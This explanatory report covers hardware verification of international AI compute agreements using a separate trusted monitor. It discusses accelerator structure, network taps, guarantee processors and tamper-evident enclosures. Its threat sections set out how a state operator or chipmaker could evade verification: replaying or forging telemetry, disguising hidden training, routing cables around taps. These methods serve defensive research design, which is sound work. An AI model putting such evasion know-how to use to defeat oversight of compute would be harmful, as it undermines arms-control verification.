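# Watching an Untrusted AI Accelerator from a Separate Trusted Monitor

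## The accelerator, the monitor and why they are kept apart

An AI accelerator is a chip that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia designs. Large models need thousands of them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100s.

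Researchers in AI governance have proposed that states agree to limit, or at least report, computation on this scale. Each party to such an agreement would want evidence about what the others' accelerators had computed. The operator (often called the prover in the technical literature) runs the accelerators and makes claims about them, and the verifier checks those claims. In the hardest case they are rival states, and the verifier has little reason to believe anything the operator's chips report. One proposal therefore leaves the accelerator untrusted. A small separate device, the monitor, watches it from outside, and both sides inspect the monitor instead.

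### The parts of an accelerator

The processor die at the centre of the accelerator is a piece of silicon that holds many copies of the same computing unit. Nvidia calls these units streaming multiprocessors, and Petrie and Aarne count 192 of them on one of its Blackwell-generation chips. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die in the same package. They hold the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the intermediate results of the computation. The connections between the die and the HBM stay inside the package, where an ordinary probe can't reach them.

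Data enter and leave the accelerator by other routes. The host bus, usually PCIe, connects it to an ordinary processor (the host CPU), which sends it programs and data. A chip-to-chip interconnect, NVLink in Nvidia's machines, connects neighbouring accelerators. A network card carries traffic to machines elsewhere in the data centre. All of these carry less data per second than the path to memory. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes a second between die and HBM, against 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. The path to memory is therefore roughly 23 times as fast as the host bus.

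The parts also come tightly packed, which matters to anyone who wants to add a device later. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs. Each compute tray has four GPUs, two CPUs and four network cards, and the NVLink switches are in separate trays.

Electric power arrives through separate conductors. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the current feeding such a chip rises and falls with its workload.

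The remaining part is the management firmware, which starts the chip and manages its clocks, security and communication with the host. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU for jobs like these, and some of those cores can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. The firmware also usually provides the telemetry, which is the accelerator's own readings of its power, temperature, clock speed and so on. Many chips can also produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement identifying the device and the firmware it runs.

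### Training and inference

An accelerator runs a modern AI model as a long chain of matrix multiplications with simpler operations in between. Inference means using a finished model. The accelerator takes an input, performs the operations in order, and produces an output. This is called a forward pass, and it does not change the model's weights.

Training also starts with a forward pass, and then measures how far the output was from the desired one. The backward pass works back along the chain to calculate each weight's gradient, which is how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser update then shifts every weight a little to reduce the error. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

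The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. In a layer with input X and weights W, the forward pass computes one product, the output Y = XW. The backward pass starts from G, the gradient of the error with respect to Y, and computes both XᵀG, the gradient for the weights, and GWᵀ, which goes to the previous layer. Each takes as much arithmetic as XW. For a model that uses all its N weights on each of D tokens (fragments of words), the forward pass takes about 2ND operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. The backward pass takes about 4ND, so training takes about 6ND in total.

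The optimiser update adds little to this count, but it has to read and rewrite every weight it trains. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect memory bandwidth to limit the update, leaving the arithmetic units less busy than in the two passes. Training on many accelerators also requires communication, because the chips must combine their gradients before the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes the resulting pattern in a large cluster as a cycle of high-power computing and low-power communication that repeats about once a second. Inference can run with far less external traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a link could have enough bandwidth for generated text but too little for gradients.

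The distinction matters because some proposals would restrict training above a certain amount of computation and leave inference unrestricted. For a sense of scale, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a US executive order that for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's A100, an older chip, does at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, ten thousand of them would need a little over a year to reach the threshold.

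### Why trust goes into the monitor

An accelerator's die has tens of billions of transistors, and a verifier cannot check them all. The chip may contain honest mistakes or hardware trojans, which are hidden, deliberate changes to a chip's design or manufacture that alter its behaviour, often only when triggered. Triggers make trojans almost impossible to find by testing. If a trojan takes effect only after one particular 128-bit number passes through the chip, a tester who tried a billion numbers every second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

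The verifier could inspect the silicon instead of testing it, but would need a design to compare the images with, and accelerator designs are mostly trade secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, allow that extensive disclosure and scanning might one day deal with an untrusted supply chain. They also give reasons to doubt the chips' security even without malice. Chipmakers compete on speed, and security features often slow chips down. A hardware flaw usually remains until someone replaces the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing. Baker and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to using one chip for both AI computation and verification, because tightening the verifying part may mean delaying or redesigning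 the whole accelerator.

A separate monitor avoids most of these problems. It can be simple and slower than an accelerator, and it need not contain trade secrets, so its makers can publish the design. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing that design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures and whose regular structure may make irregularities easier to spot, or buying the processor from three manufacturers and using the majority output of the three copies.

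The operator has to inspect the monitor too, because the device would sit next to its most valuable machines and could be used for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues would let the operator scan the devices, take apart a random sample and physically limit how much they can transmit. The verifier would want enclosures that reveal tampering, because the monitor stays in the operator's building.

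Separating the monitor from the accelerator should shrink the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the verifier's conclusion to hold. With on-chip verification, this base includes at least the accelerator's security circuits and firmware, and whatever else on the die could interfere with them. With a separate monitor, it should include only the monitor's own chip and code, its sensors and their wiring, the enclosure, and the computers that analyse the readings.

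A separate monitor can still depend on conditions outside it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns what permitted work looks like from a reference recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier makes that recording, the detector can later miss hidden training. The conditions during the recording therefore matter as much as the integrity of the sensor. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's analysis of power readings explicitly assumes that nobody can forge the meter and that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm by itself.

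A small, dedicated security device can still be insecure. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, although the module had a high certification. The monitor may also need to be larger than a simple meter with a signing key. Petrie and Aarne would like their processor to be able to repeat the work of one streaming multiprocessor, which is about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip. They also warn that a state under verification may help design the equipment and could plant a subtle weakness in it. The case for separation is therefore that a monitor is easier to inspect than an accelerator. Inspecting it is still hard, but two parties who distrust each other could plausibly finish the job.

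### How the proposal developed

In the original proposal, the accelerator would monitor itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that the accelerator's firmware should interrupt it at random moments and copy out the part of the model's weights then in its memory. The firmware would also keep a hash of the copy, a short digest that the operator could not later match with different weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the operator would have to produce a record of the training run that led to the copied weights. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide, with a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

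In this scheme, the evidence comes from the chip under suspicion. Shavit conceded that an operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's signed firmware and attestation, and relied on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. If the chipmaker colludes with the operator, there may be no damage to find. Shavit raised that possibility in a footnote but did not resolve it.

David Dalrymple proposed moving the checking into a second processor. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart described this as a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip, and thought that one version could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) gave a fuller account. It described a "guarantee processor" between the accelerator and the rest of the world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure.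 The device could enforce rules as well as watch, for instance by stopping a chip whose firmware was out of date. In the companion report, Petrie and Aarne observed that a processor on the data path can treat the accelerator as a black box.

Baker and colleagues turned this into a general argument for keeping AI hardware and verification hardware apart. Two of their six approaches to verification use external devices: network taps, and analogue sensors for quantities such as power. They acknowledged that fine-grained checks might need a device for every accelerator, which would mean millions of devices. Conclusions drawn from outside a chip would also have a margin of error that a record from inside it would not.

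Expert estimates for the broader family of hardware mechanisms range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

In 2026, several measurement studies replaced some of this opinion with data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, classified workloads using readings that the accelerator itself supplied. The workloads included 59 training workloads disguised as something else. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped an external current probe around the supply cables of a single H200, a close relative of the H100. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* covers the case where the verifier has only a meter for the whole facility. These studies, like Kimpson's, are about what kind of work ran. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied how much work ran, and concluded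 that power readings alone only weakly limit the possible amount.

### What a monitor could watch

The accelerator's structure gives a monitor three sources of evidence. The monitor can read the programs, inputs and exchanged gradients that pass over the host bus, the interconnect or the network. It can measure physical effects, chiefly the supply current but also heat, sound and electromagnetic emissions. It can also collect the telemetry and attestations that the accelerator's own firmware produces.

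The monitor's sources of data differ in how much of the operator's equipment a reading passes through before it reaches the verifier. Telemetry passes through all of it, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could invent the readings or replay old ones from permitted work. A current probe that belongs to the verifier bypasses the operator's software but yields much less detail. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that add-on power meters and interconnect monitors can verify energy use and communication patterns, but not what was computed. Intercepted data give more detail, provided the monitor can decrypt them and they come from the work the accelerator is actually doing.

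Petrie and Aarne argue for combining sources of evidence, since a cheater would have to falsify all of them consistently. That helps most when the sources can fail independently. Here a single untrusted chip, running programs the operator wrote, puts the data on the bus, draws the current and reports the telemetry. A sound probe ensures that the current is recorded accurately, but it does not stop the operator from arranging the work so that the current looks innocent. However, Gargiulo and Kulp found that the disguises they tried made training markedly slower.

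## Declared work, hidden work and false reports

Whether a disguise helps an operator depends on what the verifier wants to establish. The claim that certain accelerators trained a model is different from the claim that they did nothing else, and good evidence for one can be worthless for the other. Baker and colleagues build their account of verification on this difference. Under their scheme, the operator confidentially declares which large clusters it owns and what it ran on them, including the code, the data and the resulting weights. The verifier then has to find out whether the declaration is true and complete, and whether the rules allow the declared work.

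### Three claims about the work

The accuracy claim is that the declared work ran and gave the stated result. Baker and colleagues call this Subgoal 1.A and divide it into faithfulness and uniqueness. A declaration is faithful if running the declared program produces the declared result. It is unique if nobody could practically have produced it without doing the work. In re-execution, the verifier runs the declared work again on hardware it trusts and compares the results. This tests faithfulness but not uniqueness. For example, an operator could submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of a file labelled as data. A verifier who re-ran this code would get the declared weights, even though the code does no training.

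The compliance claim (Subgoal 1.B) is that the declared work obeys the rules. An operator can declare its work accurately and still break them, for instance by declaring training data that contain prohibited biological sequences and hoping that nobody notices. The verifier checks compliance by testing the declared models, data and code, and a monitor only supports this testing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on a data centre's links to the outside world and records evidence. A separate secure cluster would later replay the computations and test them against the rules. The recorded evidence helps show that the model under test is the one the operator used.

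The completeness claim is that nothing ran except the declared work. Baker and colleagues separate undeclared work on declared clusters (Subgoal 2.A) from undeclared clusters (Subgoal 2.B). A monitor beside an accelerator can help only with Subgoal 2.A. Baker and colleagues would look for hidden clusters by tracking samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. They also limit the claim to large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, because methods that rely on sampling and estimates may not distinguish a small violation from noise.

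A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks and will presumably choose the weakest, so Baker and colleagues estimate that a regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest subgoal. This rule of thumb doesn't account for an operator who splits the violation, hiding some work on declared machines and some elsewhere. To allow for that, they suggest stricter thresholds, such as half the overall limit for each subgoal.

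### Why proof of one job leaves room for another

Suppose an operator has 1,000 Nvidia A100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. It declares a training run that takes 360,000 chip-hours. The verifier re-executes randomly chosen segments of the run, and every segment matches. The verifier has also ruled out every known shortcut, so the accuracy claim is beyond reasonable doubt.

This evidence does not show how the other 360,000 chip-hours were used. At the A100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, those hours are enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations. Kimpson and colleagues point out that spare time allows more hidden work if that work uses a faster number format. An A100 can do 8-bit integer operations at twice its 16-bit rate, so half a month of hidden 8-bit work could contain as many operations as a full month of declared 16-bit work. Re-executing more segments would not reveal hidden work, because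 every segment comes from a list that the operator wrote.

The difficulty is a general one. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, observe that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparably simple way to prove that it lacks one. They see some relief in the fact that computing power is finite. The more of a known stock the declared work uses up, the less remains for anything else. (The stock has to be known, and a state might also make chips in secret.)

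Petrie and colleagues describe how an operator could use this to support a negative claim, in a method called compute accounting. The operator would supply a receipt for every workload, and the operations on the receipts would have to add up to the total capacity of its data centres. For Scher and Thiergart, the goal is to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. In the example, the operator would now have to explain the missing 360,000 chip-hours. It could say that the machines stood idle, which a power meter might contradict, or it could report invented work.

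Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would hash all traffic into and out of the data centre, so the verifier could sample from everything that crossed the boundary instead of relying on the operator's list. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Hidden work could still run inside the data centre, but the aim is to stop its results from leaving through the monitored links.

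### Concealing, inventing and framing

The obvious deception is to hide work that ran. The operator can omit the work from its declaration, disguise it as work the rules allow, or run it in the gaps of a declared job.

Fabrication means reporting work that did not run. Some agreements might reward it directly. For example, Baker and colleagues consider a rule under which a state gives others access to a particular model, which the state could break by secretly answering with a model that uses less compute. Fabrication can also hide other work, because the operator can attribute the compute that work used to invented jobs. The operator might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, which Baker and colleagues suggest catching by looking for duplicate submissions. It might declare inference whose outputs it can predict without running the model, and for this they suggest requiring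 the model's intermediate results. Or it might submit code full of computations whose results nobody uses, and then skip them. Baker and colleagues expect this last case to be the hardest to deal with.

The accuracy and completeness claims therefore depend on each other. The accounts prove nothing about hidden work unless the declared work is genuine. Conversely, an operator with no unexplained chip-hours has less computing power for forging a convincing training record, which Baker and colleagues count among the defences against forgery. Kimpson and colleagues must likewise assume that the declared work really ran, because otherwise the energy allowed for it could have gone into hidden work.

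The remaining deception is framing, or making an honest operator look guilty. One way to do it follows from an accounting rule that Baker and colleagues propose:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation here is the fraction of the peak rate that the work can achieve. If the manufacturer overstates the peak rate by a factor of two, an honest operator's work that filled all 720,000 chip-hours appears to account for only 360,000, and the rest looks like hidden work. If the manufacturer understates it by the same factor, a job that needs 360,000 chip-hours appears to fill the whole month, leaving a dishonest operator half its machines' time for hidden work.

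An error that large would be hard to keep up, because customers measure their own chips. Baker and colleagues also propose that the verifier compare the chips with known ones, or take some apart to work out their real speed. A discrepancy of a few per cent would be easier to miss, but it would hide much less work and give much weaker support to a false accusation.

An honest operator can appear to be cheating. Utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A careful verifier assumes a high figure, because assuming a low one would let a cheat hide extra work, but an honest operator with slow code then has chip-hours it cannot explain. Training programs also often recompute values during the backward pass because fetching stored copies can take longer, so the chip performs more operations than the model strictly requires.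 For ambiguous findings like these, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification and conduct focused investigations, and leave pauses and partial penalties for later.

The operator also needs protection against false evidence from the verifier's side. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, a passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of every hash the verifier receives, so the operator can recompute the hashes and challenge any that are wrong.

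### Who might be deceiving the verifier

Harack and colleagues plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that cheats only when it expects to escape detection. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the same idea to rival states and lets the verifier choose afterwards which of the operator's claims to check. To deter such a party, the verifier needs only a high enough chance of detection that cheating isn't worth the risk. How easily the party can cheat depends on how much of the software, firmware, silicon and building it controls.

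An operator acting alone controls the building, writes the programs, runs the host computers and has years of physical access to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues add that it chooses the number formats, the values that the chip multiplies, the clock speeds and what the machine does when idle. The operator does not control the silicon, and it should not be able to replace the firmware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an H100 has cryptographic keys fused into it at manufacture and verifies the signature on its firmware when it starts. The operator would have to defeat these protections to forge a signed report.

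A manufacturer acting alone controls the silicon, the firmware, the keys that sign it and the published specifications. "Manufacturer" here covers both the company that designs the chip and the factory that makes it. Baker and colleagues note that hardware security researchers often distrust only the factory, in which case comparing the chip with its design resolves much of the doubt. If the designer is also suspect, a perfect match may only mean that the factory faithfully copied a backdoor in the design.

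The manufacturer does not choose the customer's workloads or control the customer's building. Harack and colleagues mention that a state might deliver chips it has secretly modified to serve its own ends. Such chips might spy on the customer, fail at a bad moment or make the customer appear to be cheating. Secretly training a large model on them would be much harder, since somebody has to bring in the data and take out the weights. Keeping the modification secret inside the company is another obstacle. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

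When the operator and the manufacturer work together, they control everything except the monitor and the verifier's other equipment. The manufacturer can sign false readings, and the operator can supply the input that triggers a hardware trojan. The verifier could try to take over the right to approve firmware by revoking the manufacturer's keys, but that firmware would still run on the manufacturer's silicon. Baker and colleagues also warn that malicious firmware could hide its presence when it reports on itself.

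Different parties can face different threats at the same data centre. At a Chinese data centre full of Nvidia chips, a US verifier that trusts Nvidia only has to guard against the operator, while the operator may worry about Nvidia. If the data centre uses Huawei's accelerators, the US verifier has to allow for cooperation between Huawei and the operator. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat verification come from well-resourced states, so the design of a monitor for rival states must account for such cooperation.

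### Where the signals come from

The verifier relies partly on telemetry and attestations that the accelerator itself produces. Kimpson and colleagues object that relying on such readings requires trustworthy monitoring firmware and tamper-resistant ways to read the chip, and that neither exists yet. A signed reading can still be false, because the signature only shows whose key signed it.

Other data have to be correct because the recipient needs them. An accelerator in a training run sends gradients to its neighbours, and corrupt gradients can spoil the run. An accelerator that serves a chatbot sends text to customers, who complain if it is nonsense. How much this constrains cheating depends on the recipient. An outside customer has its own reasons to want a proper answer, but a neighbouring accelerator under the same operator's control might discard everything it receives.

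The verifier can also be the recipient of the work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), a challenger gives the accelerator memory-heavy tasks at random intervals. The tasks use data already in the accelerator's memory, and the challenger checks both the answer and the time taken. A correct answer given on time is evidence that the accelerator did the task, but it does not rule out other work running during the test.

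The verifier measures physical effects with its own instrument. Every operation uses energy, so hidden work must draw some current. However, the verifier cannot determine the amount of computation from total power alone, because many operations that each use little energy can draw exactly as much power as a few that each use more.

Each deceiver has different options against each of these signals. The claims below do not cover compliance, because the verifier judges it by testing the declared models, data and code.

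| Origin of the signal | Claims it can support | Operator alone | Manufacturer alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings the accelerator writes: telemetry, attestations | Accuracy and completeness, if the chip and its firmware are honest | Can invent or replay unsigned readings; must defeat the chip's security to forge signed ones | Can build in false readings that frame the operator | Can sign readings that fit any declaration |
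| Data that must be correct to be useful: gradients, generated text, answers to timed tasks | Accuracy; completeness only if the monitor sees all traffic | Can omit work from its declaration, or send decoy data to machines it controls | Can add suspicious traffic; wrong results risk discovery | Can hide extra data in valid traffic, using functions built into the chip |
| Physical effects on the verifier's instrument: current, heat, emissions | Mainly completeness; weak evidence of accuracy | Can choose formats, values and clock speeds that make hidden work look innocent | Can make the chip waste power, so that honest work looks excessive | Can run hidden work on a chip that is more efficient than its specifications admit |

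## Intercepting data on the host bus, the interconnect and the network

Most useful work leaves a trail outside the accelerator, because programs and inputs have to come in and results have to go out. A monitor can record this traffic by interposition, which means inserting a device between two points so that everything sent from one to the other passes through it. On a bus, such a device is a bus interposer. (The silicon interposer inside an accelerator's package is an unrelated part that joins the die to its memory.)

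### Taps and gatekeepers

A passive tap copies traffic but cannot change it. The simplest tap for optical fibre is a splitter, which sends part of the light to its destination and the rest to the monitor. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya favours splitters because they contain no electronics. The simplest kind is two fused strands of glass, which either side can check under a microscope.

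Splitting the light leaves the receiver with a weaker signal. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists as an open question whether splitting works in realistic conditions on links that send 53 to 112 billion symbols a second. Some links would also need new transceivers, the parts that convert between light and electrical signals, to work with single-mode fibre, though the paper notes that the industry is already moving to that fibre wherever it doesn't use copper.

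An active gatekeeper receives each message and sends out a fresh copy, so it can also delay, alter or block the message. This lets it enforce rules immediately, such as a bandwidth limit, and remove hidden signals. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a fibre link normally encodes data in the strength of the light, but a sender could put extra data in the light's polarisation. A tap that measures only strength would miss the extra data. A gatekeeper that converts the light to an electrical signal and back passes on only the ordinary data. However, a gatekeeper has to keep pace with the link, adds some delay, and interrupts the operator's work if it fails. The operator may also dislike giving a rival a device that can stop the operator's machines.

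A monitor could instead plug into a spare PCIe slot and request data from the accelerator's memory, which Nvidia allows other companies' devices to do. The monitor would receive responses to its requests rather than the traffic itself, so this is not interposition. Petrie and Aarne warn that the responses pass through several other components, so a sophisticated operator might falsify them. They reported in April 2025 that Nvidia's protected computing mode blocked such requests.

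### Where the monitor could sit

The host bus carries the widest variety of data. At the start of a job, the host CPU sends the accelerator its programs and the model's weights. It then sends training data or users' prompts, and the accelerator returns generated text or, during training, occasional saved copies of the weights. Gradients sent to other servers usually cross PCIe too. Petrie and Aarne think the programs could reveal what kind of work the accelerator is doing, provided that it actually runs the programs it receives.

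A PCIe interposer for an H100 would have to handle up to 128 gigabytes a second. It would also have to be electronic, because PCIe runs through copper on a circuit board, where an optical splitter would not work. In the NVL72, the CPU reaches the GPUs over a version of NVLink, so an interposer in a PCIe slot would miss the programs the CPU sends them. The H100 can also encrypt its PCIe traffic, in which case an interposer would record only ciphertext unless the operator supplied the keys.

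When a model is too large for one accelerator, neighbouring accelerators exchange intermediate results over the chip-to-chip interconnect as they work through the model's layers. During training, they also exchange gradients. A monitor on an interconnect such as NVLink would record large arrays of numbers, which Cankaya points out mean little by themselves. The operator would have to supply a manifest recording which job each stretch of traffic belonged to.

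The volume of data is a harder problem, because one H100's NVLink traffic, at its full rate of 900 gigabytes a second, would fill a petabyte of storage in under 20 minutes. The verifier would probably have to sample it. A gatekeeper on NVLink would also slow the work, because the accelerators wait for each other's results. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported only that Nvidia had suggested NVLink encryption might be possible on Blackwell chips.

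A network card carries whatever leaves the server. In training, this includes gradients bound for other servers. In inference, it is mostly prompts and replies, plus intermediate results if one copy of the model spans several servers. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card handles up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. Many cards encrypt outgoing data, so a monitor inside the card could read it but a tap on the cable could not. An operator could still keep the data from that monitor by encrypting it in software before it reaches the card. Data that stays on NVLink also never passes through the card, and in an NVL72 that can include all the exchanges among 72 GPUs.

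The links between servers and racks form separate networks. The compute network carries gradients, the storage network carries saved weights, and the front-end network carries requests and replies. Cankaya would mainly tap the front-end network, because its traffic is lighter and easier to interpret. For inference, the monitored perimeter could enclose a pod of a few hundred accelerators, so that the heavy traffic between accelerators stays inside it.

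The saving in bandwidth is large. Cankaya and colleagues assume that an accelerator generates 2,000 tokens a second and that each token leaves the data centre in about 200 bytes of packaging. A pod of 300 accelerators would send out 120 megabytes a second, about a thousandth of what one ConnectX-8 can carry. Real pods also exchange files, software and management data with the outside. Cankaya's cost estimate allows for total traffic up to 100 times the customer traffic, but nobody has published the actual mix.

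Encryption is less of an obstacle to interception if the verifier can wait to inspect the data. Customer traffic arrives encrypted, but a gateway inside the data centre usually decrypts it, so the monitor can sit just behind the gateway. If the internal links are also encrypted, Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing the ciphertext and having the operator keep the plaintext and the keys. A secure cluster could later decrypt selected records, but this doesn't help a gatekeeper that has to judge the content immediately.

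Cankaya and colleagues' gateway device hashes the contents of each packet and overwrites parts of its header in which a sender could hide a message. The replacement values must be random, and neither side should be able to choose them, so each side's device commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, with relatively cheap parts. They have not yet tested the design in hardware.

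### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor would sit much closer to the accelerator, inside the same sealed enclosure. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed design, data and programs can enter or leave only through a component called the interlock. The guarantee processor either is the interlock or has direct access to the data inside it.

Suppose an operator wants to run a job on 1,000 accelerators. The operator first declares which devices may send data to which others. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its approved recipients, either in its own table or through an outside body that can log or refuse the request. It then generates a random session key and sends an encrypted copy to each recipient. From then on it encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure, so an accelerator outside the declared group cannot read the data.

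While the job runs, the guarantee processor reads the traffic as it passes through a buffer. It logs the programs the accelerator receives and where the results go, and it can recompute samples of the arithmetic. At the end it signs a short statement, which is all the verifier learns about the model. For example, it could attest that the training run stayed below a certain number of operations.

AI work often sends the same data to many machines, so each guarantee processor saves effort by using one session key for all its recipients. However, an attacker who breaks into one device gets the key of every device that sends to it, and can read or forge those senders' messages.

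The interlock could be part of the accelerator's die, a small chip beside it, part of the HBM, or a separate network device. An interlock near the die would be harder for an operator to bypass, but it would have to handle more data and need more help from the chipmaker. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 simple operations. At that rate, 900 gigabytes a second of NVLink traffic would take roughly 7 × 10¹³ operations a second, or about 3 per cent of an H100's 8-bit capacity, and PCIe traffic would take about 0.5 per cent. They would have dedicated circuits, which would become part of the trusted base, do the high-speed work, while the guarantee processor controlled the keys and read from the buffer.

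Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to start. It is already on the data path, and modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. Operators can also replace it, as Amazon does with its own cards in its NVL72 systems. Amazon's Nitro cards already serve as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. If the card is the interlock, however, the enclosure has to contain every accelerator, CPU and NVLink switch behind it, or data could leave without passing through the card.

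Large data-centre companies have built their own network management and encryption around their existing network cards, so replacing the cards would be expensive. But reusing them could defeat the purpose of a separate monitor. Nvidia makes the ConnectX cards, and a verifier that distrusts Nvidia's accelerators has little reason to trust its network cards. Petrie and Aarne would examine existing cards first. They also propose designing an open-source processor block that several manufacturers could build into future cards.

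Petrie and Aarne estimate that the whole development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to about 40 person-years for a basic version and over 90 for a more ambitious one. If the parts fit easily into existing machines, deployment could follow in two to four years. If they don't, it would have to wait for the accelerator designers. Accelerators with the features built in might take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. Petrie and Aarne would normally accept a 1 or 2 per cent increase in the cost of a data centre, or as much as 20 per cent with strong political support.

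Petrie and Aarne don't know how often operators would have to open the enclosures for repairs, or whether a monitor can follow the precise timing of programs and memory changes on real accelerators. The logs could also become too large to manage. If each of 100,000 accelerators produced 10 kilobytes of logs a second, a job's full record would grow by a gigabyte a second, so the monitors would have to share the checking. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need a way to show from a whole cluster's traffic that only the declared work ran.

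More basically, Cankaya doubts that rival states could agree to trust any one general-purpose processor, and he recommends that researchers give this goal a much lower priority. His main evidence is nuclear arms control, where he says three decades of research produced no jointly trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. In his design, each side trusts only its own processors, and the shared parts are inspectable optical components such as splitters. This requires more equipment, because two or more devices have to repeat the same checks. His objection weakens the case for a guarantee processor more than the case for separate monitoring.

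### Physical protection

Because the operator controls the building, it could run a second cable around a tap, and even a perfect record of the tapped cable would miss the traffic on the other. It could also disconnect the accelerator and feed the tap a recording of permitted work. If it opened the monitor and stole its signing key, it could forge records without touching the tap again.

An enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident one shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which may be enough to deter an operator who cheats only when it expects to escape detection. Seals and cameras are the simplest tools, although Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals were breakable. Even so, an operator would struggle to break thousands of seals without leaving a trace on any of them.

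A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the secret keys when it detects an attack, and it can also destroy the accelerator, for instance by discharging capacitors into it. A fine mesh of conductors in the enclosure's wall has a known electrical resistance, which changes if a drill cuts the mesh. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes of voltage or temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running if the operator cuts the power. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper-response mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

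The enclosure can also be the source of the key. A physically unclonable function derives a secret from tiny irregularities in a particular object, here the enclosure wall. Damage to the wall changes the measurements of these irregularities, so the device can no longer reproduce its key. This method needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the device also has active sensors.

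Accelerators are hard to seal because a B200's 1,200 watts of heat must escape, and openings for air or coolant give an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that blocks any straight path, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that releases its heat at the enclosure wall. Sealing also complicates repairs. Cankaya and colleagues derive a rate of about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours from Meta's Llama 3 training. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have one about every 29 days. Spare accelerators could keep the rack useful for a while without anyone opening it.

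The best existing enclosures protect small security processors. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating under the US FIPS 140 standard. They knew of no public break of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM model. They thought states could probably defeat the best. Newer sensing methods are less proven. One prototype detects intrusions from changes in how radio waves travel inside the enclosure, but its detection tests used only metal probes.

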